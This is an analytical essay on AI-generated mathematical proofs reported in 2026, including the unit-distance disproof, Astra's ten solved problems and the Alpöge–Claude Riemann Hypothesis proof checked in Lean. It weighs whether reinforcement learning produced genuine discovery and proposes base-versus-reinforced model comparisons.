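In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ pairs for some constant $c$, so the exponent falls towards 1 as $n$ grows. Erdős conjectured that the exponent must approach 1 for every arrangement. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many $n$, the new arrangements have at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number.

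An internal OpenAI model generated the proof "in one shot", according to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), which presents a shorter version that mathematicians have checked. People then used Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to improve the write-up. Apart from the choice of problem, the human help seems to have come after the discovery. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line translation of the proof into Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof uses. This translation and a separate one of about 33,000 lines both take the same two earlier theorems as given.

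In August, OpenAI reported that an internal version of its Astra model had solved ten more open problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes the company's list. Astra disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns certain infinite groups. It also found the maximum volume, in every dimension, of a convex body whose centre of mass is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates. OpenAI says the tokens needed to find all ten solutions cost roughly 2,000 dollars in total. People prepared the manuscripts with Astra's help, and Astra then translated each argument into Lean. As thezvi cautions, the Lean proofs don't guarantee that all ten results establish what OpenAI claims, because a formal statement can differ from the problem it is supposed to express.

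On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some easily located ones, lie on a single line in the complex plane. The hypothesis implies that the error in Gauss's estimate of the number of primes below a given limit grows not much faster than the square root of that limit. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, gives Gauss's estimate as about 78,627.

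Alpöge contributed more to this result than anyone did to the unit-distance proof. He started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method counts the solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial with a zero at each of them. If the polynomial has degree $D$ and every zero counts at least $m$ times, the equation has at most $D/m$ solutions. For example, if the degree is 1,000 and every zero counts ten times, there are at most 100 solutions. The method uses derivatives to determine how many times a zero counts, but whole numbers have no derivatives.

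According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge credits himself with replacing the derivatives by a chain of transformations, and Claude with determining its length. He writes that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end and admits that he is not yet expert in the parts it worked out. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that his announcement did not name the version of Claude.

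Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines long. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages also accepted the proof.

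Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate check found the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which passed Rubinstein's checks by the next day.

The proof is almost certainly correct, but mathematicians can't yet follow it in ordinary language. Rubinstein's own 265-page explanation, a draft written with three AI systems, still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

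### What the results say about the dispute

The unit-distance proof supports the strong reading of AlphaGo's first prediction, that a system can outperform the people whose work it learned from. Mathematicians had studied the problem for nearly 80 years, and the model needed little help. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who called the proof the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself.

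The Riemann proof is a greater achievement but weaker evidence about the model alone. In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the mathematician Persiflage (2026) attributes Alpöge's record to some mixture of skill with AI systems and access to better models and more compute, but can't say how much each contributed. Seeing how far other mathematicians get on the same problem with the same version of Claude would help separate the two.

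Announcements of solved problems also leave out most failures. OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the company had tried Astra on other major problems without success, though it had not spent much on any of them. Anthropic reported that Claude, asked in August to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, failed but produced a different result about the Riemann zeta function. Nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many problems were attempted and how much compute was used on each.

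Confirming the second prediction from AlphaGo requires a new theorem that the starting model could not have proved in a feasible number of attempts. Nobody outside the companies can test this. Even if the base models could not have found these proofs, reinforcement learning might not be the only reason the finished systems did. They may also have benefited from long reasoning, repeated attempts, tools and, in Alpöge's case, an expert who knew which approach to try.

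A new theorem may sometimes require no new ability, only someone giving an existing model the right problem. One of Astra's ten results was a proof that non-sofic groups exist. These are infinite groups that cannot be approximated by finite ones in a certain way, and mathematicians had long wondered whether there were any. thezvi quotes a report that two models already available, OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable, have since proved the same thing in ordinary chat. Both had presumably also been through reinforcement learning, so their proofs don't show what a base model could do.

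### Why a proof checker makes rare successes usable

Suppose a model proves a theorem correctly in a fraction $p$ of its attempts, and a human referee accepts every correct proof but also a fraction $f$ of the flawed ones. The share of accepted proofs that are correct is

$$\frac{p}{p+f(1-p)}$$

If the model succeeds once in 500 attempts and the referee misses the error in 5% of flawed proofs, only about 4% of the accepted proofs are correct. With a formal checker, $f$ is close to zero, so almost every accepted proof is correct and nobody has to read the failures. Majority voting would not help because correct proofs are so rare.

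A checker can have such a low error rate because it does very little. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean checks each step against basic axioms with a small section of code called the kernel. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them.

Even a model that reinforcement learning has only sharpened could produce new theorems if it has a checker to verify its proofs. Suppose training raises the success rate on an open problem from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500. With 1,000 attempts, the chance of finding a proof rises from 2% to 86%. The trained model would probably prove something new, but the model it started from would have had a 95% chance of proving it within 150,000 attempts.

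Lean can also check an argument in pieces. Suppose a proof consists of 20 lemmas, or smaller results, and the model proves each one in 10% of its attempts. It would prove all 20 in a single pass about once in $10^{20}$ tries. If it can keep each lemma as soon as Lean accepts it, it needs about 200 attempts in total. The model's weights don't have to change, so a base model with a checker might assemble a proof that it would practically never write in a single pass. It would still have to choose useful lemmas, because Lean can only confirm that they are true.

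The formal version of the Riemann proof almost certainly relied on this kind of checking. If a model got 99.99% of lines right and its errors were independent, it would write even the 76,000-line version without a mistake only about once in 2,000 attempts. It would have no realistic chance with 17 million lines.

Until recently, models were too unreliable at translating ordinary mathematics into Lean to check much of their own work this way. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* dates the change to the summer of 2026. In early September, Anthropic announced that a swarm of agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. By November the company said it could do this in 30 hours.

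However, Lean may not have helped Astra find its ten solutions, because OpenAI says the model translated the arguments into Lean afterwards. Either Astra or the people working with it must have recognised the correct arguments by other means. The low cost makes it unlikely that Astra sampled a huge number of attempts. At an average of $200 per problem and an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, it could have made 200 attempts at each problem, using 100,000 tokens per attempt. Unless OpenAI's figure leaves out many failed attempts, Astra's success rate on these problems was probably not tiny. Its base model's success rate could be anywhere from slightly lower to practically zero.

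### The missing comparison

Persiflage borrows Litt's image of the Library of Babel, which contains every possible book. In this picture, Alpöge found the book with the proof and took it off the shelf. Persiflage later agreed with a critic that this wording understated Alpöge's role, but the image suits base models well. A base model could output almost any proof, so what matters is how long it would take to find.

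Developers could measure this by giving the base model the same compute, tools and proof checker as the reinforced model. The comparison needs at least three versions of one model:

| Version | Preparation | What a better score than the previous version would show |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A few worked proofs in the prompt | |
| Fine-tuned model | SFT on worked proofs | The effect of learning the format and useful habits |
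| Reinforced model | The same SFT, then reinforcement learning | The effect of reinforcement learning |

The fine-tuned version matters because a base model can fail for uninteresting reasons, such as not knowing when to stop or how to present a proof. Du and colleagues found that a short reinforcement run may mostly improve the format of the answers.

Equal compute could mean that every version gets the same number of tokens per problem. But reinforcement learning also uses compute, which the developer could have spent on more attempts by the base model. If training costs $C_T$, the developer uses the reinforced model on $M$ problems, and each problem gets a budget of $C_A$, then the base model's fair budget per problem is

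$$C_A+\frac{C_T}{M}$$

The second term could be far larger than the first for ten famous problems, but it is negligible for a model that answers millions of questions. Reinforcement learning could therefore be a poor investment for proving one theorem and an excellent one for a product, even if it added no new ability.

Ten problems are too few for a precise comparison. OpenAI released many more results on 6 October, 706 by Understanding AI's count, and Quanta Magazine reports that about a third came with formal proofs. These would make a good test set if the base model's training data predate the solutions. But the reinforced model solved them all, so using only these problems would favour it. The set should also include problems it failed to solve, and every version of the model should attempt all of them from scratch.

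If the base model proved most of the same theorems within its budget, reinforcement learning would mainly have reduced the computation needed to find them. If the base model failed in all of $k$ independent attempts at a problem, its success rate would be below about $3/k$ with 95% confidence. After 30,000 failures, the rate would probably be under 1 in 10,000. If the reinforced model then solved the same problem within a few hundred attempts, that would be good evidence of discovery. AlphaProof outperformed its earlier versions even when they searched far longer, which suggests that this could happen.

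### New combinations or a new move 37?

Most of what mathematicians know about these proofs suggests that they combine known techniques in new ways. The unit-distance problem is about geometry, but the two theorems that its formalisations assume come from algebra and number theory. The Riemann proof descends from Stepanov's argument. Thezvi's summary of its timeline, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, begins with a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, used an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed.

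A new combination of known techniques can still be a discovery. Understanding AI reports that in March the mathematician Terence Tao said resolving the Riemann Hypothesis would almost certainly require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. A model might have learned every part and still almost never combine them, as with the ten improbable moves in Go, so finding known techniques in the proof doesn't settle whether the model discovered it through reinforcement learning.

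*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that the proof might be mathematics' move 37. The best candidate for the move itself is Claude's proposal for the length of Alpöge's chain of transformations. For a sum over the numbers up to $X$, it proposed $\sqrt{X}$ transformations, or 1,000 for a sum up to a million. Alpöge expects this to astonish other mathematicians.

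Another candidate is a mathematical object that AI helped find, according to Quanta Magazine, despite a claim in an influential 1996 paper that it could not exist. Mathematicians now think the paper was wrong. A system that simply followed the published literature would have had a reason not to look for the object.

However, surprise is an unreliable measure of discovery. About a month before the announcement, Tao thought the Riemann Hypothesis was beyond current AI and suggested 2050 as a possible date, according to thezvi. That shows how far the result exceeded an expert's expectations, but not how improbable it was for the base model. It's also too early to judge the proof's ideas. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Fields Medalist James Maynard, who thinks the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics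 once people understand it. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University objects that it does not yet explain why the hypothesis is true.

DeepMind could estimate the probability of move 37 because it had a policy trained to imitate human players. Anthropic could try something similar with Claude's suggestion if it has kept the conversation and the base model. It could give the base model the conversation up to the suggestion, sample 100,000 continuations and count how many propose a chain of length $\sqrt{X}$. If one in 100 did, imitation could easily have produced the idea once Alpöge had set up the problem. If none did, but the model trained with reinforcement learning proposed it regularly, the suggestion would be a much stronger example of discovery than move 37.
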